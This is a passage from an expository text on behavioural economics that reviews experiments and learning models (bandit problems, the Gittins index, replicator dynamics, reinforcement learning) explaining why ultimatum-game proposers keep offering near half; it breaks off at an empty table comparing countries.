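In the first step, responders lowered their demands, but proposers did not significantly lower their offers. Responders' average demand in the last round fell from 3.45 euros in wave 0 to 1.87 in wave 1. Proposers in wave 2, who faced these more lenient responders, offered an average of 4.13 euros in the last round, compared with 4.34 in wave 0. Over the later waves, demands showed no clear trend and offers fell by only about 8 cents a wave. In the last two waves, 64 per cent of responders demanded 0 or 1 euro, but only 13 per cent of proposers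 offered that little.

Benndorf and colleagues conclude that social preferences matter a great deal for responders but do not seem to matter much for proposers. They attribute the high offers to slow learning and to uncertainty about what responders would do.

Their results also show that proposers' average offer in wave 0 was the same in the last round as in the first, while in the waves with computers offers fell by 70 to 85 cents over the ten rounds. Given that drop, proposers in wave 2 must have started at about 4.90 euros, more than the 4.34 offered to real people. Responders in wave 1 likewise started at about 3.15, almost the same as in wave 0, and came down to 1.87 with practice. Removing the other person therefore had little effect on either kind of player's first choice, except to make proposers a little more generous.

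Fairness can't easily explain this, because the responder was a computer. A proposer who had thought it through might have expected a computer copying earlier people to refuse low offers as those people had. The earlier people had themselves played against computers, but the instructions did not spell this out, so proposers could reasonably have imagined responders as strict as those in an ordinary ultimatum game.

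### How costly were the high offers?

The high offers in the last waves look less like a mistake when compared with what lower offers would have earned. In the last round, 64 per cent of the computer responders would accept 1 euro, so that offer earned 0.64 × 9 = 5.76 euros on average. If every responder accepted, an offer of 4 would earn 6 euros and an offer of 5 would earn 5. A proposer who offered 4 therefore gave up very little compared with offering 1, and may have earned more.

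Proposers would also have been slow to find the best offer from experience. After each round, a proposer learned only whether one responder had accepted one offer. Someone who offered 1 euro, was refused and went back to 4 had correctly learned that a low offer can be refused, and had no strong reason to try one again.

A proposer who dislikes risk would have even less reason to make a low offer. Before the game, Benndorf and colleagues measured how much of 2 euros each participant would put into a risky investment, and the amount did not significantly predict offers. Risk aversion by this measure doesn't explain why some people offered more than others, although everyone may have been somewhat risk-averse.

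Responders in this experiment moved most of the way to the equilibrium and proposers barely moved, but the proposers' remaining error cost them little. If every responder accepts 4 euros, a selfish proposer gains by lowering the offer to 1 euro only if more than two-thirds of responders accept it, and 64 per cent did.

### Why the designs disagree about proposers

The table gives the last-round averages as percentages of the pie. The round robin is the comparison for the tournament. Stahl and Haruvy found that most play in the tree was close to the minimum.

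| Design | Demands with fairness | Demands without | Offers with fairness | Offers without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank tournament, session 1 | about 20 | about 10 | 39.6 | 19.8 |
| Rank tournament, session 2 | about 20 | about 10 | 39.2 | 49.8 |
| Computer opponents (waves 0 to 2) | 34.5 | 18.7 | 43.4 | 41.3 |

If we apply Andreoni and Blanchard's calculation to the German responders, fairness accounts for (34.5 − 18.7) / 34.5, or 46 per cent, of their demands. Both designs give about one half despite their different payment rules, countries and opponents, which makes the estimate more believable.

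For proposers, the same calculation gives 50 per cent in session 1 of the tournament and 5 per cent against computers. In session 2 it gives a negative number, which cannot be a share. The tree suggests that nearly all of the generosity disappears. No single figure for "the part due to fairness" can describe these results.

Part of the difference is that proposers could learn more in the tournament. Each offer went to ten responders, so a proposer could calculate how many had accepted. Someone who offered 40 chips and scored 54 knew that nine out of ten had said yes. Against the computers, a proposer got one answer a round. Rank payment also strengthens the incentive, since a slightly worse offer than everyone else's can mean last place and no money, whereas the German proposers lost a few cents. Both differences favour faster learning in the tournament, as in session 1. They can't be the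 whole explanation, because proposers in session 2 had the same information and incentives and still offered half.

The designs also remove different things. The tournament and the computers remove the reason to be fair but keep the language of offers and demands. Benndorf and colleagues told participants that two players "negotiate the division of ten euros". A proposer who halves money out of habit would do so under those instructions whether or not anyone benefits. The tree keeps another person whose earnings are at stake but removes the language, so nothing triggers the habit. This would explain why offers stayed near half in the early rounds against computers but were low in the tree. In session 1 of the tournament, offers fell without any change of language, but those proposers had ten rounds of clear results to learn from.

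If that is right, many proposers start from a rule of thumb that fits ordinary dealings with people, and they need either a different view of the game or a good deal of experience to give it up. None of the three experiments tests this directly, because each changed only the payment, the opponent or the presentation. A direct test could show the game as a tree to people who know they face a computer, and describe it in words to others who face the same computer. This would separate the effect of the rule of thumb from that of uncertainty about responders. Brenner and Vriend's computer responders also remove some of that uncertainty, because they never change their behaviour and a proposer can learn which offers earn the most.

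## Do proposers learn which offer pays best?

When responders never change their behaviour, a proposer only needs to learn how likely they are to accept each offer. Brenner and Vriend gave proposers 100 rounds to learn this, and on average they did not come close to doing so. The result supports the claim that proposers rely on trial and error. Whether it also counts against their ability to do backward induction, as Capraro's summary suggests, depends on what the players knew.

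### A hundred offers to a computer

In November 1997, Brenner and Vriend had 59 people at the University of Trento's experimental laboratory each make 100 offers, giving away any whole number of slices from 1 to 9 of a 9-slice pie. The responders were computer programs, each with its own fixed acceptance threshold, and no player met the same program twice. There were three treatments, in which the programs accepted rarely, moderately often or often. The table shows the treatment in which they accepted moderately often.

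| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 7 | 51% | 3.57 |
| 3 | 6 | 54% | 3.24 |
| 4 | 5 | 58% | 2.90 |
| 5 | 4 | 66% | 2.64 |
| 6 | 3 | 79% | 2.37 |
| 7 | 2 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0 | 100% | 0.00 |

An offer of 1 pays best, and each further slice lowers average earnings by roughly a tenth or more. The same holds in the other treatments. Where programs accepted rarely, an offer of 1 succeeded 30 per cent of the time and earned 2.40 slices, while an offer of 4 succeeded 35 per cent of the time and earned 1.75. Where they accepted often, the success rates were 70 and 82 per cent and the earnings 5.60 and 4.10. Brenner and Vriend wanted to make the learning task as easy as possible, so they avoided a second peak in earnings where a player might get stuck. They also made a slice worth more lire in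 the treatments with more refusals, so offering 1 earned about 200 lire a round in every treatment and offering 4 earned about 145.

The players knew that the responders were programs with different, fixed thresholds, and that a program that accepted one offer would have accepted any larger one. They did not know the acceptance rates. They could scroll back through all their earlier offers and the replies, but had no paper or calculator.

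The average first offer was about 4 slices in each treatment. Between rounds 10 and 90, offers fell by 0.012 slices a round where programs rarely accepted and by 0.004 in the other two treatments. At those rates, a 3-slice drop would take 250 or 750 rounds. Offers fell somewhat faster near the end in two of the treatments, which is odd because players gain most from experimenting early, when they can still use what they learn.

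Proposers also offered less where programs accepted more often, and this difference emerged mostly in the first ten rounds. A proposer who knew the acceptance rates and wanted to earn the most money would have offered 1 in all three treatments. But an offer of 4 was accepted 82 per cent of the time in one treatment and 35 per cent in another, so a proposer who started at 4 and learned from the replies had much more reason to raise the offer where most replies were refusals.

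The mistake was not very expensive. Players earned just over 15,000 lire on average, about $8.80, and would have earned about 20,000 by offering 1 every time. The mistake was also hard to detect. If a player in the middle treatment tries an offer of 1 ten times and an offer of 4 ten times, the acceptance rates imply that the offers of 4 will earn more in total about 22 per cent of the time, even though 1 is a much better offer. Comparing nine offers this way quickly uses up the 100 rounds.

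### The multi-armed bandit problem

Economists and statisticians call a choice like this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at unknown rates. *Bandit Problems* (Bergemann and Välimäki) describes it as a trade-off between exploration, trying each arm to find the best one, and exploitation, playing the arm that looks best so far. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a favourite restaurant and a new one. Diners learn only about the restaurant they go to, so trying the new one may mean missing a good meal. The Trento proposers had nine arms, one for each offer.

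For a long time many people thought that nobody could solve the general problem. John Gittins found a solution in the 1970s that works by giving each arm a number, now called the Gittins index. The idea, as Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain it, is to compare each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one:

1. Take one arm and ignore the others.
2. Imagine that the only alternative is a sure payment every round, and that a player who tries the arm can switch to the sure payment at any time.
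3. Find the sure payment at which the player would be indifferent between trying the arm and taking the payment at once. This amount is the arm's index.
4. Do the same for every arm and play the one with the highest index.
5. Update that arm's index in the light of the result, and repeat.

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give index values for an arm that pays either 1 or nothing, when the player starts out thinking every success rate equally likely and each round counts 1 per cent less than the one before. An untried arm has an index of 0.87, although its expected payoff is 0.50. The index falls to 0.70 after one failure and rises to 0.91 after one success. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, call the gap between the index and the expected payoff the learning component.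 It is 0.37 for the untried arm, and it is the reason a sensible player tries arms that do not yet look best.

For the pie of 9, we multiply each value by the number of slices the proposer would keep. At the start, an offer of 1 has an index of 8 × 0.87 = 6.96, an offer of 2 has 6.09 and an offer of 3 has 5.22, so the proposer offers 1. If the responder refuses, the index for that offer drops to 8 × 0.70 = 5.60, and the proposer offers 2 next. If the responder accepts, it rises to 7.28, and the proposer offers 1 again.

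Choosing the highest index is the best strategy only under certain conditions. The most important one here is that the arms are independent, so playing one gives no information about the others. The number of rounds must also be unlimited, though this seems to matter less. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) found the index strategy almost indistinguishable from the best one with two arms and few rounds.

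### Why a near-optimal learner stays near 4

In the ultimatum game, the response to one offer is evidence about the others, so the arms are not independent. If a responder accepts 4 slices, the proposer can be sure that the same responder would have accepted 5, and should also think better of every other offer. Francetich and Kreps (2023) point out in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* that, in a related problem, the Gittins solution fails when one option is informative about another, and that the general problem is then unsolvable except in very special cases.

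Brenner and Vriend therefore simulated an approximation. Their learner begins by treating all sets of nine acceptance rates as equally likely, as long as the rates never fall when the offer rises. After each reply, it revises its estimates of all nine rates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, and then makes the offer with the highest index. In 100 simulated runs for each of the three treatments, the learner started by offering 4 and never came down to 1. After 100 rounds, its average offer was below 4 only where programs accepted often.

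The starting belief explains much of this. It implies an expected acceptance rate of 10 per cent for an offer of 1 slice, 20 per cent for an offer of 2, and so on up to 90 per cent for an offer of 9. The expected payoff is then highest, at 2.0, for offers of 4 and 5 slices.

Suppose the learner now makes only offers of 4 in the middle treatment, until it knows that exactly 58 per cent of them succeed. The table shows what it would then expect from the other offers. The calculation relies on the starting belief, under which the three lower rates are, on average, evenly spaced between zero and the rate for 4.

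| Offer | Acceptance rate the learner expects | Payoff the learner expects | True acceptance rate | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.16 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 2.03 | 0.51 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 2.61 | 0.54 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 2.90 | 0.58 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 2.60 | 0.66 | 2.64 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 2.16 | 0.79 | 2.37 |

The learner is right about how often an offer of 4 succeeds and almost right about 5, but badly wrong about the low offers. On these beliefs, 4 looks better than the offers around it. More experience with 4 will not change this, because the learner always expects 3 to succeed three-quarters as often as 4. If 4 succeeds less than 40 per cent of the time, 5 looks even better, which is why simulated offers rose in the treatment where programs rarely accepted.

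The learner could discover its error by trying low offers, but it expects to gain little from them. Brenner and Vriend's explanation is that it already learns something about the other eight offers from every reply to an offer of 4, so trying them would add less new information than if the offers were independent. When they simulated a learner that treats the offers as independent, it explored much more. It began at 1, moved up after refusals, and then drifted slowly down again. This learner used less of the available information but came closer to the best offer. By the end, 47, 56 and 64 per cent of the simulated players were offering 1 in the three treatments, in order of rising acceptance.

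Settling for the wrong arm can be rational. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) traces this point to Michael Rothschild's 1974 work. When later payoffs count for less than earlier ones, even a perfect learner may stop before finding the best arm, because searching further is likely to lose more than it gains. Perfect learners who don't discount the future and have unlimited time do find the best arm.

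It is uncertain how close Brenner and Vriend's learner comes to optimal. It revises its beliefs about all nine offers after each reply, but when it values an offer, it ignores what the reply would teach it about the others. Brenner and Vriend argue that this omission affects every offer about equally and so hardly changes the ranking, but that may not be true of low offers. A responder who accepts 1 slice would accept any offer, so a few acceptances there would raise the learner's estimates for every offer, and a perfect learner might think low offers worth testing. Nobody can check this, because computing the perfect strategy means going through every possible sequence of offers and replies. The published version of the paper calls the learner "approximately optimal", while the 2003 working paper called it optimal.

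The result also depends on the learner's initial beliefs. Brenner and Vriend did not tell players how likely the different acceptance rates were, so players had to rely on their own beliefs. Hudja and Woods warn against this in bandit experiments, because researchers then can't tell whether people explore too little or started with different beliefs. A good learner who expected acceptance rates to be nearly flat across the lowest offers, as they were, would have tried offering 1 early.

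### Two simpler ways to learn

Brenner and Vriend also simulated two learning rules that require much less reasoning. One is reinforcement learning, which repeats an offer more often the more that offer has earned. Its first offer is random and averages 5, and it treats every offer as unrelated to the others. In simulations with 1,000 players, offers fell slightly over 100 rounds and remained far from 1.

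The other follows learning direction theory, which goes back to work by Reinhard Selten and Stoecker in 1986. It moves its offer toward what would have been a better one in the last round, offering one slice more after a refusal and one slice less after an acceptance. A reinforcement learner uses its earnings from all past rounds but doesn't take into account why an offer failed. A direction learner uses only the last round, but its rule reflects the fact that a refused offer was too low and an accepted one may have been too high.

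Learning direction theory does not take into account how much an offer earns. The learner moves its offer up and down by the same step, so it tends towards the offer that responders accept half the time. From the Trento acceptance rates, we can calculate that its average long-run offer is about 5.6 slices where programs rarely accepted, 2.9 in the middle treatment and 1.6 where they often accepted. In the simulations, offers quickly reached their long-run level and stayed there.

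| Learner | What it uses | First offer | Offers over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | All replies, and the link between offers | 4 | Settle early, never reach 1 |
| Index for independent offers | All replies, offer by offer | 1 | Rise, then drift down; about half end at 1 |
| Reinforcement | Earnings, offer by offer | About 5 | Drift down slowly |
| Learning direction | The last reply only | About 5 | Move quickly, then stay flat |
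| Trento players | – | About 4 | Drift down slowly |

None of the simulated learners in the table matches the real players exactly. The players' offers started where the near-optimal learner's do, then drifted down like those of the learners that treat offers separately. Brenner and Vriend suggest that players took the link between offers into account at first and gradually neglected it. They did not ask the players about their beliefs, so this is a guess. Players who began at 4 out of habit and occasionally tried something lower would produce the same data. The players also experimented more than the near-optimal learner, which fits other experiments with several unknown arms. According to Hudja and Woods, people in those experiments choose arms with poor immediate prospects more often than theory predicts. But people explore too little when they have a single unknown arm and a safe alternative.

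*Does Reasoning Enhance Learning?* (Vriend, 1996) shows more starkly how reasoning can get in the way of learning. It considers a reinforcement learner whose responder accepts every offer. Without reasoning, the learner comes to favour an offer of 0, which earns the most. Vriend then lets the learner infer that a responder who accepts an offer of 2 would also accept any higher offer, and credit those higher offers as if it had made them.

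High offers now collect credit from every lower offer that succeeds, while an offer of 0 gets credit only when the learner actually makes it. If the learner tries each offer once from a pie of size p, the total credit of an offer x is

(x + 1) × (p − x).

For a pie of 6, the credits of the offers from 0 to 6 are 6, 10, 12, 12, 10, 6 and 0, so offers of 2 and 3 earn the most credit. For a pie of 10, offers of 4 and 5 earn the most, and these are the offers most real proposers make. The learner arrives at these offers with no sense of fairness and without ever having an offer refused.

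The effect arises because the learner adds up credits instead of averaging them. A learner who averaged them would see that an offer of 0 earns the full pie every time. Vriend replies that this takes more reasoning than the model allows, since the learner would have to notice the bias and correct for it. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the model needs a player who can draw inferences about untried offers yet cannot take an average. Such players may exist. The formula closely matches the offers of 40 to 50 per cent in real experiments, but this is weak evidence for the mechanism because many other accounts predict the same offers.

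### Does slow learning show a failure of backward induction?

Backward induction requires the proposer to predict how the responder will answer each offer, which takes some knowledge of what the responder wants.

The players in Trento knew that a program that accepted an offer would also accept any larger one, but they didn't know why it rejected any offer. A program has no use for money, so players could not reason that it would take 1 slice because 1 is better than nothing. A player who reasoned that way anyway would have offered 1, which was the best choice, but the reasoning would have been wrong, since the programs rejected that offer between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. An offer of 1 earned the most only because Brenner and Vriend had set the acceptance rates to make it so.

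The failure to reach 1 therefore shows slow learning under uncertainty, not an inability to think ahead to the responder's choice. Brenner and Vriend do not claim otherwise. They take the first offers as a sign that players understood the structure of their task reasonably well, and their case against convergence rests largely on the simulated learner that comes closest to making the best use of the evidence. The term "bounded rationality" fits their reinforcement and direction learners, which are limited in memory or inference, much better than it fits this near-optimal learner. The near-optimal learner has too few rounds and a mistaken first guess, and its only shortcut is to value each offer without considering what the reply would teach it about other offers.

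In Johnson and colleagues' three-round bargaining game, players knew that their robot opponents would follow the equilibrium, so anyone who could do the reasoning had all the information needed to find the best offer. The players' high offers are therefore evidence of limited reasoning, unlike the Trento offers.

Brenner and Vriend also say that fairness cannot have mattered, because no responder earned anything. That is true for a player who thinks about it, but the design may have led players to treat the programs as people out of habit, as players seem to have done in the first rounds of Benndorf and colleagues' experiment. Each program had an identity number, and its reply came after a delay of 5 to 15 seconds, during which the screen asked the player to wait for player B. Brenner and Vriend added the delay partly to suggest that the programs were making serious choices.

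### When proposers know the acceptance rates

If slow learning is the whole explanation, proposers who know the acceptance rates should make the best offer at once. Qi and colleagues tested this with 634 students at three Chinese universities, each of whom played 200 rounds against a computer. The students could offer 50, 100, 150 or 200 of 200 points, and the lowest offer earned the most on average. The 425 students whose cautious offers were described earlier saw the exact acceptance rates every round. The other 209 were told only that larger offers were more likely to be accepted.

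Students who had to learn the acceptance rates offered 90.8 points on average, and students who were shown them offered 74.4. Offers fell only slightly over the 200 rounds. Between the first fifty rounds and the last fifty, the average went from 92.6 to 88.5 among students who had to learn the rates, and from 76.8 to 72.3 among those who were shown them. The best offer was 50, so the two groups offered 40.8 and 24.4 points too much. Knowing the rates therefore removed about 40 per cent of the excess, and the remaining 60 per cent can't come from ignorance of what responders do. The groups came partly from different universities, but this made no significant difference to offers.

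Individual students differed a great deal. About 17 per cent of those who saw the rates offered 50 in all 200 rounds, while none of those who had to learn the rates did.

Students who could read the rates did not have to forecast anything and only had to pick the offer that earned the most on average, but most of them did not pick it. Qi and colleagues looked for the reason in two tests that each student took separately.

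The probability-matching test measures how well people handle probabilities. In each of ten rounds, a computer shows a 1 with probability 0.7 or a 0 with probability 0.3, and the student guesses which will appear. Always guessing 1 is right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess 1 in about 70 per cent of rounds, to match the odds, which makes them right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Just under half of the students always guessed 1. Among students who knew the acceptance rates, those who always guessed 1 offered 66.9 points on average, and the rest offered 81.3.

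The other test measured attitudes to risk through a series of lottery choices. After controls for both test results and other characteristics, proposers who guessed consistently offered about 15 points less, and those who passed the risk test offered about 10 points less. Men offered about 9 points less than women, a gap that neither test explains. Among students who had to learn the rates, the two tests barely predicted offers, perhaps because learning the rates was hard for everyone. The tests predicted offers better once Qi and colleagues left out a few students who seemed confused.

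The students with the highest offers also reacted more strongly to the previous round. Qi and colleagues compared 96 women who failed both tests, and offered 87.3 on average, with 64 men who passed both, and offered 59.4. The women tended to repeat an offer that had just succeeded and to change one that had just failed. The previous reply added no information, because the screen showed the acceptance rates. Some proposers thus seem to follow a trial-and-error rule even when they can see these rates.

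Dislike of risk is a less convincing excuse over 200 rounds than in a single game, because the students were paid for their total points and luck tends to even out over many rounds. A player who always offers 50 expects 13,200 points, and one who always offers 100 expects 11,000. By a rough calculation, the player who offers 50 finishes ahead about 96 per cent of the time. A student who prefers 100 because of the risk has to be treating each round as if it were the only one, as Qi and colleagues assume students do, and that is itself a kind of limited reasoning. Caution makes more sense in the usual ultimatum experiment, where the experimenter pays for one round drawn at random.

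Risk aversion also explains the Trento offers poorly. For a player with the square-root utility used earlier, the best offers in the middle treatment are 1 and 7, which give the same expected utility (0.5 × √8 = √2 ≈ 1.41). An offer of 4 gives 0.58 × √5 ≈ 1.30, the lowest of any offer from 1 to 7. A cautious player who knew the acceptance rates would have offered either 7, which was certain to be accepted, or 1.

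Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 325 other students and computers that accepted offers more often, including 74 per cent of 50-point offers instead of 44 per cent. Offers fell to 71.9 points among students who had to learn the acceptance rates and to 62.8 among those who knew them. As in Trento, higher acceptance rates led to lower offers even though the best offer had not changed.

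### What this means for human responders

Brenner and Vriend conclude that we should not expect offers to converge to the subgame-perfect offer in standard ultimatum games. They are probably right, but their experiment supports this less directly than it seems to, because the minimal offer is usually not the best reply to human responders anyway. The Trento programs accepted 1 slice in 9 up to 70 per cent of the time, far more often than most people would.

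The near-optimal learner starts by believing that each extra slice adds about ten percentage points to the chance of acceptance, which is much closer to how people respond than to how the programs did. Its first offer of 4 is a large mistake in Trento but a good choice against most human responders. Real players may have started near 4 for the same reason. They had dealt with people all their lives but never with these programs, so it was sensible to expect an offer of 1 to be refused.

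Slow learning explains why offers change little, but not why they start near half. In the simulations, the first offer was 4 or 1 depending only on whether the learner thought of the offers as connected. Where proposers already offer close to the best reply, as in several of the countries discussed earlier, they have little to learn, so the Trento result doesn't help explain their offers.

Whether proposers learn matters more where the best-paying offer is far below the customary one, because responders there are lenient or have become so. Proposers would then need to try low offers to discover that they pay better, and the Trento players mostly did not discover this, even with ten times as many rounds as in the usual experiment. The same may have happened in Benndorf and colleagues' experiment, where responders' demands fell by almost half and the next group of proposers hardly reacted.

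Proposers do learn from human responders when the feedback is clear enough. Grosskopf (2003), in *Reinforcement and Directional Learning in the Ultimatum Game with Responder Competition*, compared the ordinary game, repeated with random re-matching, with one in which a proposer faces three responders at once. Proposers began by asking for similar shares in both games, but over the rounds they came to ask for significantly more when facing three responders. If each responder accepts a low offer with probability 0.3 and decides independently, the chance that at least one of three accepts is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent. Low offers would then usually be accepted in the three-responder game and rejected in the ordinary game, which gives proposers in the ordinary game some reason to go back to offering near half.

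## Can learning on both sides keep offers high?

The computer responders in Trento never changed their thresholds, but human responders can learn too. If they learned to accept small amounts, proposers would gradually discover that small offers earn them more, so the size of offers depends largely on which side learns first. When a low offer is refused, the proposer loses more than the responder, so proposers may stop making low offers before responders learn to accept them.

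### A game with two offers

Gale and colleagues study this idea in a game with only two offers. A fair offer gives each player 2, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, but both get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers and responders come from two large populations. Let x be the share of proposers who make the fair offer and y the share of responders who refuse the low one.

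The model of learning is the replicator dynamics, a set of equations from biology in which a strategy spreads at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Nobody in the model reasons about the game. Strategies might spread, for example, because people disappointed with their earnings copy someone else.

A fair proposer always earns 2, while one who makes low offers earns 3(1 − y) on average. The fair offer is therefore better by 2 − 3(1 − y) = 3y − 1, and the share of fair proposers changes at the rate

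dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 1).

Responders earn the same from fair offers whatever they think of low ones. A responder who accepts low offers earns 1 more whenever one arrives, which happens in a share 1 − x of games, so

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(1 − x).

Fair offers spread as long as more than a third of responders refuse low ones. That share is always falling, but it falls more slowly when fewer proposers make low offers, because refusing then costs responders less. Refusing low offers costs a responder an average of 0.5 a round when half of proposers make them, and 0.01 when one in a hundred does. If the share is still above a third when low offers have all but disappeared, fair offers will persist.

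We can solve this race exactly, because dividing one equation by the other shows that x / (y(1 − y)²) stays constant as the populations learn. If half of the proposers start out fair, fair offers win only if more than two-thirds of responders start out refusing low ones. If proposers learn k times as fast as responders, the constant becomes x / (y(1 − y)²)^k. When half of the proposers start out fair and half of the responders start out refusing low offers, fair offers win once k is a little over four.

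| Fair proposers at the start | Refusing responders at the start | Proposers' speed of learning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Same as responders' | Fair offers peak at 59%, then die out |
| 50% | 70% | Same as responders' | All offers become fair; 50% of responders would still refuse a low one |
| 50% | 50% | Five times responders' | All offers become fair; 40% of responders would still refuse a low one |

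The outcomes in the last two rows are Nash equilibria, because a proposer who switched to a low offer would earn less, but they are not subgame-perfect.

### Adding mistakes

These equilibria might survive only because low offers disappear completely, so that nobody ever tests the responders. Selten's original argument for subgame perfection relied on the fact that people occasionally make mistakes, and Gale and colleagues therefore add some. In every period a small share a of proposers and a small share b of responders confuse the game with another one and learn a strategy that suits the wrong game. Half of these confused players end up with each strategy. The equations become

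dx/dt = (1 − a)x(1 − x)(3y − 1) + a(½ − x)

dy/dt = −(1 − b)y(1 − y)(1 − x) + b(½ − y).

Suppose nearly all proposers are fair. Their mistakes now produce a trickle of low offers, which teaches responders to accept. The responders' own mistakes pull y back towards a half, where the fair offer is the better one (it earns 2, against 1.5 for the low offer). For small amounts of noise, the two forces balance when

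b/a = y(1 − y) / ((3y − 1)(1 − 2y)).

For y between a third and a half, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, the forces can't balance and the populations end up at the low offer. If they are noisier than that, a stable state with fair offers exists alongside the one with low offers. When 0.1 per cent of proposers and 1 per cent of responders make mistakes, about 47 per cent of responders in the fair state would refuse a low offer, but only about 0.12 per cent of proposers make one. Only the ratio of the two noise levels matters, so the result holds even when mistakes are extremely rare.

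The result depends on the payoffs. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, and half of responders accepted, a low offer would earn 2.5 on average, more than the fair offer. Mistakes could then keep offers fair only if confused responders mostly refused low ones.

Gale and colleagues argue that responders would be noisier because people with limited attention think hardest about the games in which they have most at stake. A responder who faces mostly fair offers, or who would only get a tiny offer, loses almost nothing by being careless.

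### From two offers to forty

For the full game, Gale and colleagues simulated populations that divide a pie of 40, with offers and thresholds from 1 to 40. Players started out spread evenly over all the strategies.

| Responders' noise compared with proposers' | Offer on which proposers settled |
|---|---|
| Ten times as high or more | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth or less | 1 |

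When the noise depended on how much each side had at stake, responders were two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers, and the offer was 9 in all sixteen versions tried.

An offer of 9 out of 40 is 22.5 per cent, about half of what real proposers offer. Starting from higher offers and demands doesn't raise the final offer much. When all proposers and responders started at 10 or more, they nearly always ended at 10. Gale and colleagues also let up to 95 per cent of the confused players offer and demand an equal split, and the results hardly changed. A responder who insists on 20 when proposers offer 9 earns nothing, so learning soon removes that demand.

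Gale and colleagues warn against taking the exact figure seriously, because other assumptions about mistakes give other figures. They attribute the higher offers in experiments to the customs of everyday bargaining, which subjects start from when they begin to learn. In everyday bargaining, the responder can often shop elsewhere or gain a reputation for toughness, so power is more evenly divided and responders customarily get larger shares.

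On this account, players in a ten-round experiment are still early in the learning process. Refusal rates suggest the same, because fewer than one game in a thousand ends in refusal once the model's populations have settled at the noise levels given above, whereas refusals persist into the late rounds of real experiments. But this also means that the model's main achievement, its long-run result, has never been observed in the laboratory. The simulations imply that offers would fall to about a quarter of the pie if subjects played long enough.

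Gale and colleagues treat talk of fairness as a way people explain, after the fact, what they have learned to do. They cite an experiment by Binmore and others in which pairs of players named their claims at the same time. The experimenters used early rounds to steer groups at random towards different equilibria. Afterwards, a group's typical claim predicted very well which claim its members called fair. The experiment shows that practice can shape people's idea of a fair share, but not that ultimatum responders refuse low offers without caring about fairness.

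### Learning by reinforcement

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of individual players. Each player has a number, called a propensity, for every strategy. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the strategy just used and leaves the others alone:

q_k(t + 1) = q_k(t) + payoff.

The chance of choosing strategy k is its share of the total,

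p_k(t) = q_k(t) / (sum of all q(t)).

Players need to know only what they have earned. They have no beliefs about the other player, and cannot do backward induction.

In their version of the ultimatum game, the pie is 10, the proposer keeps between 1 and 9, and the responder's strategy is the smallest share they will accept. Each player's propensities add up to 10 at the start, so if they are all equal, each strategy has a propensity of 1.11 and an 11 per cent chance of being chosen. When a proposer offers half and the responder accepts, the propensity of that offer rises to 6.11 out of 15, which gives it a 41 per cent chance of being chosen again. When a responder with a threshold of 1 accepts an offer of 1, the propensity of that threshold rises to 2.11 out of 11, which gives it a 19 per cent chance. The increase in probability is therefore more than three times as large for the proposer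 as for the responder.

If a responder who would accept 1 and another who insists on at least 4 are both offered 5, each accepts and adds 5 to the propensity to use their own threshold. Fair offers therefore reinforce both thresholds equally, and responders can learn the difference between them only from low offers, which proposers soon stop making.

The propensities also grow with every payoff, so each new payoff changes behaviour less and learning slows. Roth and Erev tried three variants. In the first, players dropped strategies whose chance of being chosen fell below 1 per cent. In the second, they sometimes tried strategies close to successful ones, and in the third they also slowly forgot the past. All three gave similar results for the first few hundred rounds. In the variant with forgetting, proposers reached the minimal offer, but this took up to a million rounds. Roth and Erev therefore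 argue that for experiments the path of learning matters more than its end point.

### Why the same learners reach equilibrium in other games

Roth and Erev applied the model to two other games in which the subgame-perfect equilibrium gives nearly everything to one side. These were the market game described earlier, in which nine proposers compete for one responder, and the best-shot game, which Vesna Prasnikar and Roth had tested in 1992.

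In the best-shot game, the first player chooses how many units of a public good to provide, and the second player sees that choice and then chooses their own amount. Both players benefit from the larger of the two amounts, and each pays 82 cents for every unit they provide. Four units are worth $3.70 to each player. If the first player provides nothing, the second does best to provide four units and earns 3.70 − 3.28 = $0.42, while the first player earns $3.70. This subgame-perfect outcome is about as lopsided as a 9 to 1 split.

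In the experiment, when both players knew each other's payoffs, every first player had learned to provide nothing before the tenth and last round. By that round, the most common outcome was for the first player to provide nothing and the second to provide all four units. A second player who wanted to punish the first could have provided nothing, at a cost of 42 cents.

The difference lies in how much the first player risks. In the simplified best-shot game that Gale and colleagues also analysed, a first player who provides the four units earns $0.42, and one who provides nothing earns $3.70 if the second player steps in. Providing nothing is therefore better if second players step in more than about 11 per cent of the time (0.42/3.70). In the two-offer ultimatum game, a low offer is better only if more than 67 per cent of responders accept it. First players in the best-shot game therefore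 learn to provide nothing long before second players have finished learning to step in, so second players remain under pressure to do so.

In the market game, a proposer who is outbid earns nothing, even if the responder would have accepted the offer. Offers rise because proposers compete, and the responder doesn't have to learn anything.

### How well the model matched the data

Roth and Erev took the players' starting propensities from the first two rounds of each experiment and ran 100 simulations. The table compares the four countries of the 1991 study. Figures are demands (the share out of 10 that the proposer keeps), and the ranges cover the three variants of the model.

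| Country | Commonest demand in the experiment, round 10 | Simulations with a commonest demand above 5, round 10 | The same, round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
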